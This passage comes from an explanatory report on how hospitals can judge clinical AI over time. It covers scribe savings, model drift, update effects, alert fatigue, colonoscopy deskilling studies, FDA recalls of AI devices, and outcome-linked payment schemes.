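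The same applies to scribes. A clinician with 24 scheduled hours a week who saves 16 minutes for every eight of them gains about 37 hours over a 46-week working year. On paper, this time is worth about $4,400 at $120 an hour, which nearly covers a $4,800 licence. But the hospital pays a salaried clinician the same as before. In the five health systems, the extra income was about $2,000 in visit fees, and adding this to the $4,400 in a business case counts some of the same hours twice.

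National data do not yet suggest that AI has cut hospitals' wage bills. *AI Adoption and Hospital Performance* (2026) examined 2,979 American hospitals in a 2022 survey, before AI scribes were common, and found that those using more AI had more admissions but also higher payroll and operating expenses. Large, busy hospitals tend to adopt more technology, so the survey cannot show that AI raised their costs. To check whether an AI system has saved money, a hospital can compare its spending on salaries, overtime and outside contractors with that of similar departments without it.

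## Do the gains last? Evidence over years

A hospital pays for a clinical AI system every year, so a benefit that fades after six months can turn a good purchase into a bad one. Most trials are too short to show whether a benefit fades. The Kenyan trial of AI Consult followed patients for 14 days, and the Taiwanese ECG trial followed them for 90. Some outcomes also take years to appear. A cancer that software finds today might not have killed the patient for another ten years, if ever.

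### The few long studies

Very few studies have followed a clinical AI system in use, or its patients, for more than a year. MASAI, which followed women for two years after screening, is the main one that measured patients' health. The first Kaiser Permanente hospitals to use the company's early-warning system had used it for more than two years by the end of its evaluation, but the evaluation followed each patient for only 30 days after an alert.

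Three other studies of systems in use ran for more than a year, but they measured the software or the staff. *Validation is not enough* (Kopanitsa, 2026) tracked the accuracy of four prediction models for 18 to 24 months. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) counted how often Norwegian doctors found polyps (growths in the bowel) between November 2021 and June 2025. *Long-Term Staff Acceptance of an AI-Supported Radar-Based Bed-Exit Surveillance System* surveyed hospital staff in 2021 and again in 2024.

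Some studies follow patients for years without the software affecting their care. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, researchers ran Google's software on 115,973 old British mammograms and checked which women developed cancer over the next 39 months. The software marked a quarter of the interval cancers. It might have helped find those cancers earlier, but the study can't show whether the women would have lived longer.

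The gap is most striking in colonoscopy, where many randomised trials have shown that AI helps doctors find more polyps. It is still unclear whether finding more tiny polyps prevents deaths from bowel cancer, because long-term follow-up is lacking, according to *Human-machine collaboration in colorectal cancer screening*, a 2026 review. ACCEPT, a large study still under way, should help answer this, according to *Artificial Intelligence in FIT‐Positive Colonoscopy*.

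### When patients and data change

A model learns patterns from old records, and those patterns can change after a hospital installs it. Doctors order different tests, nurses fill in a new form, or the hospital starts admitting older patients. Statisticians call the resulting loss of accuracy "drift".

Kopanitsa studied four systems in one large health care organisation and excluded any whose model, thresholds or purpose had changed, so any problems came from the systems' surroundings and not from an update. The table compares tests before launch with results from the seventh month of use onwards.

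| What the model predicts | Area under the curve, before launch | Area under the curve, later | Calibration slope, before launch | Calibration slope, later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer to intensive care within 24 hours | 0.82 | 0.78 | 1.01 | 0.71 |
| Sepsis | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.99 | 0.69 |
| A diagnosis in specialist clinics | 0.84 | 0.82 | 1.02 | 0.85 |
| A bad outcome within 30 days of a scan | 0.86 | 0.79 | 1.03 | 0.89 |

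Calibration is the match between predicted and actual risk. If a model predicts a 20% risk for each of 100 patients, about 20 of them should have the event. A calibration slope of 1 is ideal, and a lower slope means that high predictions are too high and low ones too low. If the published slope and intercept for the intensive care model come from the same fitted line, patients with a predicted risk of 80% had an actual risk of about 65%.

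Calibration also worsened sooner than the area under the curve. In the first six months, the intensive care model's area under the curve fell only from 0.82 to 0.81, while its calibration slope had already fallen to 0.88. A hospital that checked only the area under the curve would have noticed the problem late, and in the meantime the alert threshold would no longer have matched the level of risk that staff assumed.

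The decline was associated more with missing and late data than with changes in the patients. Vital signs and laboratory results were increasingly unavailable when the model needed them. This is useful because a hospital can count missing inputs the same day, whereas confirming the diagnosis model's answers took two to eight weeks.

These are correlations from four unnamed systems, reported by a single author. Part of the apparent decline could also come from alerts that worked, since an alert that prevents an event looks like a false alarm. That is probably not the main explanation for the intensive care model's decline, because the share of cases that ended in a transfer stayed between 8.7% and 9.1%. Kopanitsa did not measure patients' health, so it is unknown whether the drift harmed anyone.

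Live data can also differ from older data as soon as a tool is in use. When researchers moved Google's mammogram software from old images to 9,266 live cases at 12 British sites, the data differed enough that the software needed a new threshold. They found this out safely because the software's output did not affect any woman's care.

### When the software changes

Updates can suddenly change a system's results. *Post-deployment monitoring and safety reporting of AI medical imaging devices*, guidance for British hospitals from the Royal College of Radiologists (2026), describes a clinic that used AI to read mammograms. After a routine upgrade to the mammography equipment's software, the AI flagged nearly half of all examinations for recall for more tests, three times the earlier rate. The AI had not changed, but the images had slightly different contrast and processing. The clinic set a new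 threshold for the upgraded equipment, and the rate returned to normal.

The guidance also describes an update to AI that measures lung nodules, small spots on a chest scan that may be cancer. When staff ran old scans through both versions, the nodule counts differed in 80% of cases. In about 20% of patients, the measured size differed enough to change the follow-up plan. Doctors judge a nodule largely by whether it grows, so a patient scanned before and after the update might appear to have a growing nodule when only the software has changed.

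Even a clearly better version of the software can make things worse for some patients. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* is a Norwegian comparison of two versions of the software used in MASAI. The newer version gave its top score to 58 cancers found at screening that the older one had scored lower, but it lowered the score of 11 that had been at the top. Among interval cancers, 24 lost their top score and 23 others gained one. The newer version also gave the top score to 31.4% of the healthy women whom radiologists had recalled by mistake, compared with 25.2% for the older one. Radiologists who see that score might recall more such women.

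The College advises each department to put one person in charge of monitoring, check the AI's answers regularly against biopsies or final diagnoses, and repeat the check after any change to the software or scanners. In its example, the AI and the radiologists disagree about a collapsed lung in 3% of cases at one audit and 8% at the next, a rise large enough to justify reviewing the cases. British regulations already require hospitals to keep a list of the software that helps interpret images made with radiation, including the current version and year of installation. Evaluators need that list to work out which version was used on a given patient's images.

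This work takes time that the software was meant to save. In the Royal College of Radiologists' *Regulating the use of AI in healthcare* (2026), 56% of radiology departments report that AI has not changed their workload and 37% report that it has increased it, so at most 7% reported a reduction. The College wants a single national monitoring system because each new tool currently needs its own.

### When staff stop responding

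Staff may also pay less attention to alerts over time. According to *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows*, frequent and unspecific alerts lead clinicians to override decision support or switch it off.

The longest-running evidence comes from the survey of staff about a radar device that warns when a patient at risk of falling is getting out of bed. Between 2021, when the hospital was choosing the system, and 2024, ratings of its usefulness, reliability and benefit to patients changed by only 2 to 8 percentage points. Ratings of false alarms, missed exits, disturbance and the burden on staff got clearly worse. Staff seem to have still valued the device but found it more tiresome. The survey cannot show whether they also responded to its alarms more slowly, which matters most when a patient is about to fall.

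An early-warning system can lose much of its benefit if staff gradually respond to fewer of its flags. In the invented hospital whose system saves 1.44 lives per 1,000 admissions, staff respond in time to 60% of the correct flags. If that fell to 40%, the system would save 0.96 lives per 1,000 admissions. At the invented price of $12.70 per admission, preventing one death would cost about $13,200 instead of $8,800. An audit of the software's predictions would not detect the problem, because they would be as accurate as before.

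Hospitals can watch for this by tracking how often users override an AI's recommendations, which Digital Health Canada lists among the basic measures for organisations with little data. A rising rate could mean that staff are tired of good alerts or that the alerts have become worse. Staff response can also improve. At Penda Health in Kenya, coaching halved the share of visits with an unresolved red alert.

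### When clinicians lose unaided skill

Deskilling is the loss of a clinician's unaided ability after relying on a tool. The best-known evidence comes from Budzyń and colleagues' 2025 study in The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology, which covered four Polish clinics that began using AI to find polyps in late 2021. The research ran from September 2021 to March 2022, according to Reiss in *AI use in colonoscopies may erode doctors’ tumor detection skills, study finds*. After the clinics introduced AI, its use in each colonoscopy was randomly assigned.

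The researchers then compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after, according to The Lancet's *Routine AI assistance may lead to loss of skills in health professionals*. The comparison covered more than 1,400 procedures by experienced doctors. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that the share in which doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. If the two groups were about equal in size, the 95% confidence interval for this fall is roughly 1.5 to 10.5 percentage points.

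The main objection is that this is a before-and-after comparison. Random assignment prevented doctors from reserving easier patients for days without AI, but it could not ensure that patients in early 2022 were comparable to those in autumn 2021. Doctors may also have been busier, or have adjusted to working with a new system. Three months is far too short to show a lasting loss.

The doctors may also have kept their skill but made less effort. According to Scientific American, the study proposes that continuous use of AI can make clinicians less motivated and less focused when they work without it. A doctor used to seeing a box around each polyp may search less carefully when no box will appear. Less effort would harm patients just as much as lost skill, but it should be easier to reverse. Yuichi Mori, a co-author, told the magazine that the finding needed confirmation and that nobody had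 yet found a remedy.

Mori also took part in the Norwegian trial, which found no lasting change in either direction. Its 13 doctors each performed colonoscopies before the clinic introduced AI, while they were using it, and after the clinic removed it. The trial measured the share of colonoscopies in which they found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After its removal |
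|---|---|---|---|
| Seven with 100 to 1,000 earlier colonoscopies | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six with more than 1,000 | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. After its removal, their rate was not significantly different from the starting point when Pedersen and colleagues adjusted for differences between the doctors (odds ratio 1.03, interval 0.79 to 1.34). The experienced doctors showed no gain with the AI and no significant fall after its removal (0.93, interval 0.76 to 1.12). However, that interval is consistent with a fall from 28% to about 23%, nearly as large as the fall in the Polish study.

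The last phase had little data for some doctors, as three of the seven less experienced ones performed only 14, 17 and 25 colonoscopies in it. These doctors were also about a year and a half further into their careers than in the first phase, so ordinary learning could have hidden a loss of skill.

The two studies may both be right because they measured different situations. The Polish doctors were using AI for some patients and not others, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it altogether. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect fades once doctors stop using AI. This fits the idea of relaxed effort, but a clinic that keeps its AI could still see the effect when the software fails or is unavailable. Pedersen and colleagues also describe a study by Okumura and colleagues that recruited patients for three years and found no decline in performance in colonoscopies done without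 AI, though it too could not separate the effect of AI from that of experience.

Deskilling would also distort evaluations. Suppose doctors find adenomas in 28% of patients before a clinic adopts AI, and afterwards find them in 28% with the AI and 22% without it. A trial that starts after adoption would measure a gain of six percentage points from the AI, although patients are no better off than before and the clinic now depends on the software.

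### When manufacturers recall a device

Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, traced 903 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by the end of August 2024. Manufacturers had recalled 43 of them (4.8%), meaning they had to correct or withdraw the product. The typical recall came 458 days after authorisation, so a hospital that tried each device for its first year on the market would have seen fewer than half of the recalls.

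Devices without published clinical evidence had more recalls.

| Did the device have a clinical performance study? | Devices | Recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 505 | 13 (2.6%) |
| No | 218 | 17 (7.8%) |
| Information missing | 180 | 13 (7.2%) |

The threefold difference shrinks a great deal in a model that accounts for other features of the devices. For a typical device with no reported problems, the estimated chance of a recall within a year was 3.7% with a clinical study (plausible range about 1% to 13%) and 4.9% without one (about 2% to 17%). Ren and colleagues also accept a weaker standard of evidence than usual, an 80% probability that a feature raises the risk. Their results are compatible with clinical studies preventing recalls but do not establish it, partly because a company that skips clinical studies may well be careless in other ways too.

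Whether a product included hardware made much more difference. Manufacturers recalled 12.1% of products that combined software with a physical device and 2.1% of stand-alone software, so some of the 43 recalls may have had little to do with AI. The most commonly reported problems with the recalled devices were in how people used them (12 devices), followed by the software itself (11).

A low recall rate is weak evidence that a device works, because software failures can be harder to notice than a broken pump. When software misses a tumour, the radiologist may well have missed it too, and then nobody files a report. For 826 of the 903 devices, neither the FDA's database nor the European safety notices contained any report.

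### Judging a version that no longer exists

By the time a study has run long enough to settle these questions, the product it tested is usually out of date. When MASAI's results on interval cancers appeared in 2026, a newer version of its software had been available to clinics for more than a year. Language models change even faster, and OpenAI replaced GPT-4o soon after the Kenyan trial of AI Consult. If a trial of a language model ran for five years, hospitals would probably no longer be able to buy that model when the results came out.

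One option is to evaluate the service rather than a single version of the software. For example, researchers could compare breast screening with and without AI for five years, letting clinics install updates as they are released. This would help a health system decide whether to keep paying for AI-supported screening. But the average result can hide a harmful version. If the software prevents three deaths per 1,000 patients in each of its first two years and then causes one per 1,000 in each of the next two, the average over four years is still one death prevented per 1,000. Researchers would need to record the date of every update and analyze each period separately.

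A hospital could also keep a comparison group after adoption by withholding the alerts for some randomly chosen patients. Suppose a hospital group's early-warning system flags a fifth of its 150,000 admissions a year and lowers the death rate among flagged patients from 6% to 5.28%.

| Share of flagged patients whose alerts the hospital withholds | Time to detect the benefit reliably |
|---|---|
| Half | About 1 year |
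| One tenth | About 3 years |

Keeping a comparison group without the alerts is the strongest way to tell whether the alerts caused a change, because that group goes through the same winters, staff shortages and changes of patients as everyone else. Withholding the alerts is easy to defend while nobody knows whether they help. Once they clearly do, it becomes hard to justify, and the hospital would have to compare the new version with the old one instead. That difference will usually be smaller and so take longer to detect. The comparison group's results can also get worse if staff lose the habit of spotting sick patients for themselves, as in the invented colonoscopy example.

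Testing each update before it goes live is much quicker. *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (Shah, Hines and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company Canvas Medical does this for its AI scribe. Twenty clinicians spent 919 hours writing scoring guides for 823 cases, most of them from real visits. Each new version of the scribe writes notes for the same cases, which costs about $3,600 in computing.

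Over seven versions, the median score rose from 84% to 95%. Almost all of the rise came at once, when the company switched to newer language models. Earlier changes to the scribe's instructions and structure had made no visible difference. A hospital should therefore ask its supplier to announce changes to the underlying model, which users might not otherwise notice. The study is limited because several of its authors work for the company, the live feedback consists of 107 comments over three months, and the scores measure the quality of the notes, not patients' health. Developers who repeatedly test against the same 823 cases may also tune the product to them.

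The cheapest approach is to rely on an early measure that predicts a later outcome. A well-known example in colonoscopy is the rate at which doctors find adenomas. Pedersen and colleagues cite research showing that patients of doctors who find more of them are less likely to develop or die of bowel cancer later. This link may not hold when AI raises the detection rate, because the research compared doctors with one another. A doctor with a high rate probably looks carefully for everything, including the large and awkward growths that are most dangerous, while the extra growths found with AI are mainly tiny. The Norwegian trial partly avoids this problem by focusing on polyps of at least 5 millimetres. Only a study such as ACCEPT can show whether the link holds for AI.

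Retesting can supplement a long trial. If the trial showed that a service helps patients, and a new version does at least as well as the old one on the same stored cases, the benefit probably carries over, provided staff use the new version in the same way.

### Payment and approval that depend on results

Regulators are moving towards continuous checks, but mostly on the software. In Britain, an independent commission's blueprint for regulating health care AI, published on 10 September 2026, recommends continuous monitoring in real use, according to the Royal College of Radiologists' *RCR welcomes expert commission's blueprint for healthcare AI regulation* (2026). In January the College had asked the regulator, the MHRA, to review a product after every significant change to its model. The MHRA's *AI Airlock Phase 2 Programme Report* examines a lighter alternative, in which a manufacturer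 agrees in advance which changes it may make and how it will test them, so that small updates don't each need a full review. None of these proposals would by itself show whether patients are healthier.

Four other schemes come closer to patients' results, or at least ask about them.

| Scheme | What it asks for | Does it cover AI? |
|---|---|---|
| Germany's prescribed health apps | How much patients use the app, how satisfied they are and how they rate their own health. Under a 2024 law, at least a fifth of the price must depend on results from 2026 | Only AI inside an app that patients use |
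| Medicare's ACCESS model (United States) | Results such as blood pressure, blood sugar, pain or depression scores. Full payment depends on enough patients reaching their targets | Clinics may use AI but need not |
| Early value assessment by NICE, the body that advises the English health service on treatments | Data that fill the gaps NICE has identified, which hospitals and companies collect while the product is in use | Yes, including software that looks for fractures on X-rays |
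| The FDA's request for comments, September 2025 | Nothing from manufacturers. It invited views on how to measure AI devices in real use and how to detect drift | Yes, AI devices specifically |

The German and American payment schemes are too new to have produced much evidence. The German price rule applies from January 2026. Medicare announced ACCESS in December 2025 as a ten-year programme starting in July 2026, so a full year of results won't be available before mid-2027. Neither scheme was designed for the systems hospitals buy most, such as image readers, early-warning systems and scribes. NICE's scheme covers some of these, and the Royal College of Radiologists tells departments to ask suppliers whether a product is under such an assessment and how hospitals will manage the data collection.

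Paying for results also brings back the problem of attribution. Suppose a clinic enrols 100 people because their blood pressure was above 140 on one occasion, with an average of 150. Blood pressure varies from day to day, and some of these people had higher readings than usual that day, so the group's next readings might average 145 without any treatment. A scheme that pays for improvement since enrolment would credit the software with those five points and reward the company for choosing patients whose readings were about to fall anyway.

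NICE is well placed to avoid this. It recommends a product for use before the evidence is complete, so hospitals will adopt it at different times anyway. If the health service randomised the order, as the Korean researchers did in VITAL-MD, the hospitals still waiting would form a comparison group at almost no extra cost.
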